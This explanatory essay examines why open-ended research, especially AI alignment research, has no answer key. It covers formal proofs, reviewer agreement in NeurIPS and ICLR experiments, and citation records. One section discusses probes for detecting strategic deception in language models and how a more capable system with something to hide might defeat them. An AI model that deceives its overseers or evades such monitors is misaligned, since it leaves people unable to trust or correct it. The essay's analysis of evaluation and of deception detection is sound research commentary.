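# Why judging the quality of open-ended research lacks an answer key

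## What would an answer key for research be?

Research evaluation means deciding how good a piece of research is. Journal editors do it when they choose what to publish, funding bodies when they choose what to pay for, and researchers when they decide whose results to build on. AI developers have recently become interested too, because they want AI systems to do research, and it is hard to train a system to do something well without a way to tell when it has.

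An answer key, like the one a schoolteacher uses to mark arithmetic, is a standard for telling good work from bad that does not depend on the marker's opinion. Researchers mostly work without one. A related term, ground truth, means the correct label or outcome against which someone can score a judgement, such as whether a patient diagnosed with cancer really had it. When ground truth is missing or slow to arrive, people use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they care about, as citation counts stand in for a paper's importance. Generation means producing a piece of work, and evaluation means judging how good it is. Verification is evaluation that ends in a firm yes or no. Much current thinking about AI rests on the hope that evaluation is easier than generation.

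### Work that comes with a key

Anyone who doubts that 348 + 275 = 623 can redo the addition, and everyone who does it correctly gets the same result. But as the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking takes little work when the marker has a list of correct answers that someone worked out beforehand.

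Programmers prepare their keys in the same way. A unit test is a short program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the one the programmer expected. It covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include, and it doesn't check whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project. To judge that, *benchmarking real work* suggests asking a project's maintainers whether they would merge an AI-written change, which again depends on opinion. Unit tests have most of the five properties that Wei says make a task easy to train AI on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, a checker can handle many solutions at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it yields a ranking.

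Computer-checked proofs have the strictest answer key. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls it "an incorruptible referee". But somebody still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one, and no program determines whether the question was worth asking. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean version, while the human author chose the questions, selected the results, and checked that the main formal definitions and statements were right.

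Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a critique of an AI-generated argument about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, for a fluid under a specially designed outside force. The critics found discrepancies between the announced argument and its formal version in Lean, and argued that checking the formal proof does not establish the prose one. The formal theorem stands whether or not the critics are right. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) describes using Lean to make sure that an argument was airtight, but still says of one theorem that "we did not feel that we had a proof", because a formal check does not convey why a proof works or how it might generalise.

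Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics made a similar complaint in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that the value lies in understanding but argued that what counts as understanding changes over time. So even in mathematics, the field with the best answer key, people who accept the same theorem can disagree about its value.

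### Alignment research, and why people want AI to do it

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Some of it involves experiments on existing models, such as testing for dishonest behaviour or studying their internal workings. Other work is closer to theory, such as working out how someone could supervise a system that knows more than they do.

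People want AI to do this work because there may be a lot of it and little time. Jan Leike, then co-leading an OpenAI team devoted to the problem, told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that an AI workforce grows far faster than a human one because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs". Joe Carlsmith warns in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that if AI labour speeds up the building of more capable AI while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans", the humans may run out of time. Any plan to use AI this way needs some way to tell whether its research is good, but "We often don't have ground truth labels" for that, as Leike wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

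### A probe with 95 per cent accuracy

An invented paper illustrates the difficulty. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the text deceptive if the total passes a threshold. In the paper, researchers tell a small model to lie in half of 2,000 conversations and to answer honestly in the rest. They fit the weights on 1,000 of the conversations and test the probe on the other 1,000, where it labels 950 correctly. They report that the probe detects deception with 95 per cent accuracy.

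Someone now has to judge the paper. The questions, from most to least checkable, run roughly like this:

1. Does the code run?
2. Does the 95 per cent replicate?
3. Does the probe track deception, or something that accompanies it?
4. Will it work on a stronger model?
5. Was the work worth doing?

The question of whether the code runs has a full answer key, because anyone can download the code, start it, and see whether it finishes or crashes. The accuracy figure comes close, since another team can refit the probe and measure its accuracy. Deciding whether 93 per cent counts as a replication takes some judgement, but the two teams could agree on a tolerance beforehand and would then have nothing left to argue about.

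Deception is harder to label with confidence. The 95 per cent figure measures how often the probe agrees with the researchers' labels, and they applied the label "deceptive" wherever they had told the model to lie. But a model that lies on instruction may not be deceiving anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples they would need to test such a detector. They are concerned with strategic deception, a system's systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and other behaviour can look the same. The model may be playing a role, or acting on a trained reflex, much as an opossum plays dead. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere.

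Experiments can help with this. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. One way to find out is to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers can test a language model with similar variations, which gives them evidence but nothing like a list of correct labels.

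*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a high score can leave unclear what was measured. It deals with probes that researchers fit only on conversations where the model should answer truthfully. In those conversations the true answer is always the answer the task prescribes, so the data cannot show whether a probe detects truth or the prescribed answer. The two can be distinguished only when the task prescribes a falsehood, and then every positive example under one reading is a negative example under the other. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so swapping the labels turns a score of *x* into 1 − *x*. A probe that scores 0.374 at detecting truth, which is worse than chance, therefore scores 0.626 at detecting the prescribed answer. In one comparison, a judge could not have distinguished two probes by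 their scores on truthful examples kept back from the fitting, because both were perfect, yet the probes scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same further trials.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025) tested real deception probes on models of different sizes. On models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the probes did no better than chance. Above 7 billion, they reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy, and on versions with extra training in reasoning they passed 90. The trend suggests that probes like the invented paper's could work on stronger models, although a judge might wonder how that paper got 95 per cent from a small one. But the largest model in the study had only 14 billion parameters, and the deception consisted of arguments for wrong answers to factual questions. The probes might not work on a much more capable system with something to hide. Checking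 this directly would require giving such a system a real opportunity to do harm and watching what it did, which is why *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) calls tasks of this sort "unsafe to verify".

Suppose the accuracy did carry over, one response in a thousand is deceptive, and the probe errs on 5 per cent of both honest and deceptive responses. Out of a million responses, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and 49,950 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be right. That might be excellent if a flag only sends the response to a quick second check, but useless if a person has to read every flagged response.

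Whether the paper was worth doing depends on all of this and on what else its authors could have done with the time. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) observes that any future in which its safety research matters will already have been transformed by AI, so a judge has to picture that future before weighing the paper. Experts picture it differently. In the interview with Filan, Leike described "a lot of disagreement among experts" about the most promising directions, and Carlsmith asks whose judgment decides what counts as "top-human-expert alignment research". Judging a paper's worth in this way has almost none of the five properties on Wei's list.

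### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks, and tasks people get wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls tasks at the two ends of this range "crisp" and "fuzzy". A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Most research mixes the two. Work on the probe, for example, included the crisp task of writing its code and the fuzzy task of deciding which conversations to label deceptive. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) calls automated alignment research as a whole "a hard fuzzy task".

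Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but almost everyone can tell, so people can supply good labels. Judging is harder for a narrower class that Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. A larger panel of judges would help if their errors were random, because the errors would partly cancel, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share, and it makes the wrong answer look more certain.

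Bowkis and colleagues use the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example is awkward in one way, because we now know the physicists were wrong thanks to experiment and theory that eventually provided an answer key. Where there is still no key, nobody can demonstrate whether current judgement is sound. Bowkis and colleagues count deciding what a probe result implies about a system's alignment among the hard-to-supervise tasks. That seems plausible, but they argue for it mainly from the history of science and the structure of the problem, without a measured error rate for alignment researchers.

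Leike describes two usual ways to get ground truth for a fuzzy task: run the thing and see what happens, or pay someone more expert for better labels. For the probe on a much stronger model, running it may be dangerous, and a better expert may not exist.

### Three kinds of domain

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" domains, they ask whether a clear quantitative measure improved. In "normal science", they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted or which interpretation fits the data. Carlsmith thinks humanity's record here is fairly strong, and credits repeated contact with experiment together with formal methods such as mathematics. In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor formal methods are available, so judges can only think about the work and argue. His usual examples are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks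 the human record is much weaker. He grants, though, that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers.

The invented paper combines these kinds of research. Its accuracy figure is a score to improve, and another team could try to reach 97% on the same conversations. The claim that the probe tracks deception belongs to normal science, because it implies testable predictions about what the probe will do when the model is role-playing or sincerely mistaken. If the paper ends by arguing that such probes would help control a far more capable system, that part is conceptual.

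Conceptual research need not stay conceptual, because Carlsmith classifies research by how it can be checked when it has to be judged, not by the kind of thinking that went into it. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Similarly, researchers can now run experiments on some ideas about deceptive AI that began as pure argument.

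Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree about the middle of the probe paper. Carlsmith is hopeful about experimental alignment research because he considers it about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that the experiments are only proxies, and that somebody must still judge what they imply about a system that nobody can safely test. Both descriptions seem right for the probe paper, and which one matters more depends on whether a reader wants to know about the small model or its successors.

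On questions an answer key can't settle, a judge of the paper faces three separate problems: disagreement, delay and dependence on values. Competent readers reach different verdicts from the same results. The facts that would show who was right, such as how well the probe works on models several generations later, arrive after a funder or developer has had to decide. Similarly, it would take years to learn whether Wei's imaginary diet of bison and broccoli is good for people. Even with all the facts, readers would still disagree because of their values. Someone who fears deceptive AI most and someone who would rather the researchers had worked on AI-assisted fraud could agree about everything the probe can do and still disagree about whether it was worth building.

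## How often do expert reviewers agree about the same paper?

Without an answer key, nobody can directly measure how often reviewers judge a paper correctly. But organisers can give the same paper to two groups of reviewers and compare their verdicts, as NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has done twice. Computer science conferences publish papers. Authors submit full papers, three or four reviewers score each one, the authors reply, the reviewers discuss, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends acceptance or rejection. Most accepted papers appear as posters, and the few that a committee rates most highly become talks, called spotlights and orals.

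### The same papers, judged twice

In 2014 the NeurIPS chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, randomly picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. They divided the reviewers randomly and the area chairs by hand, so that each committee had people who knew each subject. Of the 170 papers, 166 completed the review process, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 26 per cent (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Cortes had predicted 25 per cent and Lawrence 20.

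By 2021 the conference had more than five times as many submissions, and its new chairs wanted to know whether growth had made the decisions less consistent. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) report duplicating 882 papers. Each copy had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, none of whom knew that a second copy existed. Each paper's authors knew, and had to answer both sets of reviews. This time the two committees reached different decisions on 203 papers, or 23 per cent.

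| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| One accepted, one rejected | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Split decisions, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Acceptances that the other committee would have refused | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The last two rows show the same disagreements as shares of different totals. In 2021 the committees disagreed on 203 papers, which was 23 per cent of the papers both committees reviewed. But the two committees made 401 acceptances in total, and 203 of those were for papers the other committee rejected. An accepted paper therefore had about a 50 per cent chance of being rejected by the other committee. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a later paper on the same experiment, concludes that about half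 of the list of accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its reviewing.

Neither experiment is precise. The 2014 sample was so small that Cortes and Lawrence think a second committee might have kept anything from 38 to 64 per cent of the accepted papers. In 2021 some authors worked harder on the copy that was already doing well, and for 50 papers they replied only to the reviewers who had given the higher average score. That could have made the two committees disagree more.

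### Allowing for chance

Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of submissions would still agree about most papers. The chance that the first would accept a given paper and the second would reject it is 0.25 × 0.75. The reverse is equally likely, so they would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5 per cent of papers. A disagreement rate of 23 per cent is about two fifths lower than chance would produce.

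The committees disagreed on 26 per cent of papers in 2014 and 23 per cent in 2021, but the apparent improvement is mostly a side effect of accepting a smaller share of papers, which leaves less room to disagree. Two committees choosing at random would disagree on 38.7 per cent of papers at the 2014 acceptance rate of 26.2 per cent, and on 35.1 per cent (2 × 0.227 × 0.773) at the 2021 rate of 22.7 per cent. In both years, the actual committees disagreed only about a third less often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa measures this reduction on a scale where zero means agreement no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. Both experiments score between 0.33 and 0.35.

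### Why the committees split

After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues took the 203 papers on which the two committees had disagreed, showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, and asked why the decisions differed. They received responses about 99 of the papers. In 48 per cent of the responses, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 per cent, the area chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 per cent, the area chair thought the other committee had been right.

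Some committees disagreed because they valued the same contribution differently. In other cases, one committee caught a factual problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. If one committee noticed that the invented probe paper counted every instructed lie as deception and the other didn't, they might well disagree, and the first would have the better argument.

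Area chairs had also marked which of their recommendations could go either way. Ignoring disagreements that involve those recommendations cuts the split rate from 23 to 16 per cent. The 16 per cent figure isn't comparable with the 35 per cent for random committees, because the same allowance would lower their rate too.

To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. Using about 6,000 scores from 2014, they estimated the variances of these parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for harshness, the remainder accounts for 1.27 of 2.55, or about half the variance. They call this half subjective and the shared half objective, but these labels can mislead, because the "subjective"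 half includes real flaws that only one reviewer spots, such as a broken proof, and the "objective" half includes any prejudice that all the reviewers share.

The personal part of reviewers' scores may account for more than half of the variation. The committees' average scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean that they ranked and spaced the papers identically. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the 0.50 their model gives, but that figure is for two single reviews, and each committee averaged at least three. Averaging three scores cuts the personal part to a third, so the model should give about 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42) = 0.75, well above the observed 0.55. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) worked backwards from 0.55 and found that the personal part would have to be 2.45 times as large as the shared part,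 or 71 per cent of the variation. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, so some of their agreement comes from the committee rather than the paper.

### An estimate from ICLR's public reviews

Experiments like these take a lot of work because hundreds of papers have to be reviewed twice. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) tried to get the same number from existing reviews. ICLR, another large AI conference, publishes its scores and decisions, and Huang used 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025.

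The method has three steps:

1. Compare how much scores differ between papers with how much they differ among reviewers of the same paper. If the reviewers of each paper give it similar scores while the papers vary widely, most of the variation comes from the papers. Huang puts the papers' share at 38 to 58 per cent, depending on the year.
2. Use past decisions to estimate which combinations of average score and spread get a paper accepted.
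3. Have a computer invent two fresh sets of scores for every paper, as if two new groups had read it, apply the decision rule to each set, and count the splits.

In 1,000 simulated rounds, with as many reviewers per paper as ICLR typically used each year, the imaginary committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers. That is about the same as the NeurIPS rate, but ICLR accepts a larger share of the papers that reach a decision, about 40 per cent in recent years. Two committees that each accepted 40 per cent of papers at random would disagree on 48 per cent of them, twice the 24 per cent that Huang estimates for 2025. If the estimate is right, ICLR's reviewers are noticeably more consistent than those in the NeurIPS experiments.

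The simulation may overstate how often reviewers agree. Huang tested it by adjusting the simulation of ICLR 2021 to NeurIPS's acceptance rate and comparing the result with that year's NeurIPS experiment. For a fair comparison, Huang left out 118 of the 882 NeurIPS papers, which their authors had withdrawn after seeing the first reviews and which the chairs had counted as agreed rejections. The real committees disagreed on 203 of the remaining 764 papers, or 26.6 per cent, which is slightly less than a third below the rate expected by chance. The simulation gave 21.9 per cent with four reviewers, apparently the usual number at NeurIPS that year, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. With three reviewers it gave 24.0 per cent, a difference that sampling error could explain.

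Huang suggests two explanations. One is that ICLR's public scores date from after the discussion, when reviewers have moved towards each other, and the method wrongly counts some of that convergence as quality. The other is that the simulated area chairs follow a fixed rule, while real ones have their own opinions. Adding randomness to the simulated chairs' decisions raised the four-reviewer figure to 25.7 per cent, close to the real one. The test is better at detecting overestimates of reviewers' reliability than underestimates. The simulation still passed, with 25.6 per cent, when Huang made the reviewers about twice as noisy, but failed badly, with 11.5 per cent, when Huang made them much more reliable. Huang also describes the analysis as exploratory, having made several of the choices after seeing results. It supports the claim that reviewers are far from consistent, but doesn't establish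 precisely how inconsistent they are.

Whether reviewers agree less than they used to depends on which scores are used. Huang finds no robust trend up to 2025. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, used the scores reviewers gave before any discussion to simulate a conference that accepts the top 32 per cent of papers. A second set of reviewers would have accepted 56 per cent of the papers the first set accepted in 2023, but only 47 per cent in 2027, compared with 32 per cent if papers were chosen at random. The reviewers thus eliminated 36 per cent of the disagreement expected by chance in 2023 and 22 per cent in 2027.

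The reviewers may not be to blame. Up to 2025, reviewers of the same paper differed about as much as before, but fewer papers earned clearly high scores and more scored near the cutoff, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides the outcome. Most of the drop between 2026 and 2027 came from a coarser scoring scale and fewer reviews per paper. The two results are compatible, because Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend in the final scores.

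### Reviewing the reviews

A conference that wants to improve reviewing by identifying its good reviewers needs someone to judge their reviews. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliably people can do this. At NeurIPS 2022, 7,740 authors, reviewers and area chairs gave 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews on a seven-point scale.

To measure disagreement they took two people who had rated the same two reviews and checked whether both preferred the same one. Leaving out ties, the two people disagreed about 30 per cent of the time, and random ratings would make that 50. By the same measure, reviewers of papers at NeurIPS 2016 had disagreed 25 to 30 per cent of the time. Here 70 per cent agreement removes two fifths of chance disagreement, while the 77 per cent agreement between the 2021 committees removed only a third, so the lower raw figure is the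 better performance. (Ignoring ties helps it somewhat.)

In a randomised trial with 458 people and ten reviews, Goldberg and colleagues showed some participants an original review and others a version padded with repeated headings, repeated summaries and the paper's own abstract. The padding increased the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful, yet the padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Authors were also biased towards positive reviews of their own papers, rating those that recommended acceptance 1.4 points higher than those that recommended rejection, even when the reviews were of similar length and outsiders had rated them about equally.

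Disagreement seems to persist even among people who know the work intimately. Goldberg and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which researchers who had written several papers together disagreed about those papers' relative contributions 32 per cent of the time.

### Twelve hours against a thousand

Jan Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) argues that evaluation is generally easier than generation, and uses the 2021 NeurIPS experiment as its main evidence that this holds for research. He estimates that writing a paper takes a few months of full-time work, or more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews at three hours each take 12 hours. Yet the committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions and, according to Leike, on accepting papers rated as orals or spotlights 94 per cent of the time. He calls this "an incredibly high agreement rate", much higher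 than the 70 to 80 per cent typical of people labelling AI outputs for OpenAI.

The committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers and agreed on 77 per cent. Committees choosing at random, at the same acceptance rate, would have agreed on 65 per cent. The real committees rejected 77.3 per cent of the papers on average, so a committee that rejected every paper unread would have agreed with them slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

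The comparison with OpenAI's labellers is also weaker after accounting for chance. If they were choosing the better of two outputs, as is usual for this kind of feedback, random choices would match half the time. In that case, agreement of 70 to 80 per cent means they disagreed 40 to 60 per cent less often than they would by chance, a larger reduction than the NeurIPS committees achieved.

Beygelzimer and colleagues report that each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other had picked for spotlight talks, 13 out of 25 in one direction and 13 out of 23 in the other. Spotlight papers were no more likely than other accepted papers to be accepted by the second committee, although the 94 per cent figure makes their acceptance sound almost certain.

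The agreement rate makes sense only as a share of all 882 papers. One committee chose 29 for talks and the other chose 25, with three in common. They therefore differed on 48 papers and agreed on 834, or between 94 and 95 per cent, and neither had chosen nearly all of those 834. Committees that chose 29 and 25 papers at random would also agree on 94 per cent. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the improvement over chance at 3 per cent, but these counts give about 8. Either way, the agreement rate is very weak evidence of whether reviewers can recognise the best work.

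The 2021 results still support part of Leike's argument. The committees accepted 99 of the same papers, compared with about 45 expected by chance. Counting shared rejections as well, they agreed on 107 more papers than random committees would have. So a dozen hours of reading does yield information about a paper that took months to produce. Leike claimed only that evaluation is easier for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and added that this doesn't prove the same of alignment research.

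Much of that information probably concerns easy cases. In the model that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the NeurIPS experiments, a paper in the top 0.5 per cent gets in 98 per cent of the time, and a paper in the bottom half gets in 5 per cent of the time. A paper ranked between the top 10 and the top 25 per cent gets in only 51 per cent of the time, even though it deserves a place at a conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. The exact numbers are uncertain because the model assumes a particular spread of quality, but the pattern fits what the area chairs said about borderline papers. The experiments give more reason to trust reviewers to reject plainly bad research than to choose between two respectable papers.

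In the same model, increasing the number of reviews per paper from three to eight would raise the acceptance rate of papers between the top 3 and the top 10 per cent from 74 to 90 per cent, but would take nearly three times the work. Extra reviewers would not remove a bias that reviewers share, and such a bias would count as good judgement in any model that, like this one, defines quality as whatever reviewers have in common.

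The main difficulty with using agreement as evidence of correctness is that reviewers can share a bias. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers according to how many references they include, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. The padding trial found a real bias of this sort, a preference for long reviews. A panel whose members all had that preference would agree more often and so look more reliable.

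Discussion can also raise agreement among reviewers without improving their judgments. Arbuzov and colleagues found that at ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 before rebuttal and discussion to 0.33 afterwards. When they simulated similar score changes with no new information about the papers, agreement rose but the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell from 61 to 58 per cent. Real discussions do sometimes correct mistakes, and we can't tell from the scores how often. But in the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the two committees barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after, which suggests that reviewers were mostly converging on their own committee's view.

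AI judges can be very consistent. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the NeurIPS design with four models from OpenAI and Google, each accepting the top quarter of the same papers. Models from the same developer disagreed less than human committees had. So did many pairs from different developers, although some of those pairs agreed less than chance would predict. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models give a more reliable signal of quality. The signal is certainly more repeatable, but two similar models may agree because they make the same mistakes. Where models from different developers agreed poorly, at least one of each pair must have been judging badly or judging something other than quality.

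Cortes and Lawrence see some use in inconsistency. They argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for different committees to make different ones, because a mistake that every committee repeats can keep a whole type of paper out.

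## Does time reveal which research was good?

Reviewers judge a paper before anyone has had a chance to use it. If they could wait twenty years, they would know whether others built on the result, refuted it or forgot it, and that record might serve as the missing answer key. People who study science usually track this through citations, the references later papers make to earlier ones, because databases count them for millions of papers.

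### Papers that wait decades for readers

Citations to most papers peak soon after publication and then decline. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that gets few citations for a long time and then suddenly gets many. Researchers used to identify these papers by choosing cut-offs, such as a minimum number of years with few citations, so the results depended on which cut-offs they chose. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) introduces a measure that needs no cut-offs and applies it to 22 million papers from more than a century of natural and social science.

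Their "beauty coefficient" compares a paper's citations with a straight line. On a graph of citations per year, the line runs from the year of publication to the paper's best year. For each year up to the best one, they take the height of the line minus the actual citations, divide by the actual citations (or by 1 if there were none), and add up the results:

*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*)

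Here *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t* after publication and *ℓₜ* is the height of the line. Suppose a paper gets no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20. The line rises by two a year, so the shortfalls are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and *B* is 90. If a paper's citations climb steadily to 20, they stay on the line and *B* is zero. If the 20 citations arrive only in year 50, *B* is 490.

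In the data of Ke and colleagues, a score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1 per cent, and about 318 puts it in the top 1,000. So a paper that took fifty years to reach 20 citations in a single year would rank among the most extreme cases in the data. No gap in the scores separates sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, which is why Ke and colleagues say that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

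Delayed recognition is uncommon by most standards. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years, and only 52 of them, or about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two. The count leaves out papers that only began to attract citations in year eight or later. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) used a longer window, allowed a few early citations, and put the chance at about one in a thousand. A funder who assumed that papers with few or no citations in their first five years would remain little cited would seldom be wrong. One exception is Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis. Ke and colleagues date the start of its surge in citations to 2002.

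"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" (2015) investigates why some papers are recognised late by comparing the work that cites them before and after their citations jump. In 1977, for example, Wayne Zachary published a study of how a small social group split in two, and mapped the ties between its members. Almost nobody cited it until network scientists began writing programs to find communities inside networks. Girvan and Newman tested their method on Zachary's group in 2002, and it became a standard benchmark because everyone knew how the group had divided. A reviewer in 1977 could hardly have given the paper credit for this, since the field that needed the data did not exist. For about 80 per cent of the 1,000 papers with the most delayed recognition, at least three quarters of the citations come from other disciplines.

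A lack of citations does not always mean neglect, though. Number 14 on the list is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. By the coefficient, it was dormant until 1994. But Niels Bohr published a reply within months, and physicists debated it for decades, although few of them were writing the kind of paper that would cite it.

### The world without the paper

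Even a complete record would not be enough to measure the value of a piece of research. That value is the difference between the world with the research and the world without it, and nobody ever observes the world without it.

When two people make the same discovery, the difference either of them makes can be small even if the discovery is enormous. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay setting out natural selection, which Darwin had been working on for about twenty years. Without Darwin, biologists would probably have had the basic idea at about the same time, but without the mass of evidence in *On the Origin of Species*. In such cases, a scientist mostly makes the discovery happen sooner, and adds whatever the other discoverer would not have done.

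The value of a discovery can't be divided among papers by asking what each one changed. Suppose a result is worth 100 units and two teams find it independently in the same month. If either team had not done the work, the world would have lost almost nothing, so each contributed roughly zero, although together they contributed 100. Now suppose the result needs data from one paper and a method from another, as the community-finding work needed both Zachary's map and an algorithm. If either paper were missing, there would be no result, so each contributed 100, for a total of 200. Any rule for sharing out the value is a convention, and the historical record can't show that it is right.

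The influence of negative results is even harder to trace. Suppose a second team tests the invented deception probe on conversations in which the model is playing a role, finds that it fails, and publishes the failure. Five laboratories that had planned to build on the probe drop the idea, saving three months of work each. They publish nothing about the projects they never started, so the paper reporting the failure may get no citations. A mistaken paper, though, can get hundreds of citations from people correcting it.

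### What citations count

Early citations are good predictors of later citations. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) compared them as predictors with the journal or conference where a paper appeared, which reflects what reviewers thought of it. Among about a million biomedical papers from 2016, those with at least 20 citations in the following year averaged 56 in their fourth year. Papers in *Science*, which had the highest average of the 50 journals and other outlets compared, averaged 30. Predictions weaken with time. These papers' citations in 2017 had a correlation of 0.82 with their citations in 2019 but only 0.54 with those in 2023.

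This may show that readers recognise good work quickly. But early citations may also lead to more citations, because people find papers through the reference lists of other papers. Citation counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Citations also favour some kinds of work. Church and colleagues observe that the most cited papers tend to help other people make progress, as datasets, software tools, benchmarks and surveys do. A paper that settles a question may get few citations, since "the last word on a topic is not cited." Cortes and Lawrence add that citation counts leave out adoption by industry and effects on public policy. These omissions are serious for AI safety, because a method that a company quietly builds into its systems may matter more than one that fifty academics cite.

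### Early scores against later records

With those reservations, researchers can check reviewers' verdicts against what later happened to the papers. At the 2014 NeurIPS conference, two committees judged the same sample of papers. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 accepted papers. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the result. The correlation between reviewers' average score and later citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

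They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which other good conferences had published. For these papers the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but real. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the review process identified poor papers well but good ones badly.

Part of that contrast may be a statistical side effect. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it predicts much less about who is best among professional players, because they are all tall. Accepted papers' scores likewise bunch together near the top, so they predict less. If scores follow a bell curve, one straight-line relation between score and (logged) citations holds for every submission, and the conference takes the top quarter, then a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.29 among all submissions and about 0.15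 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15, and the 0.22 is itself uncertain, so chance could nearly account for the remaining gap. These assumptions are rough (the 680 traced papers are probably better than the ones nobody could find), but they make it hard to conclude that reviewers lose their judgement at the top of the range. Their scores may carry only a little information across the whole range.

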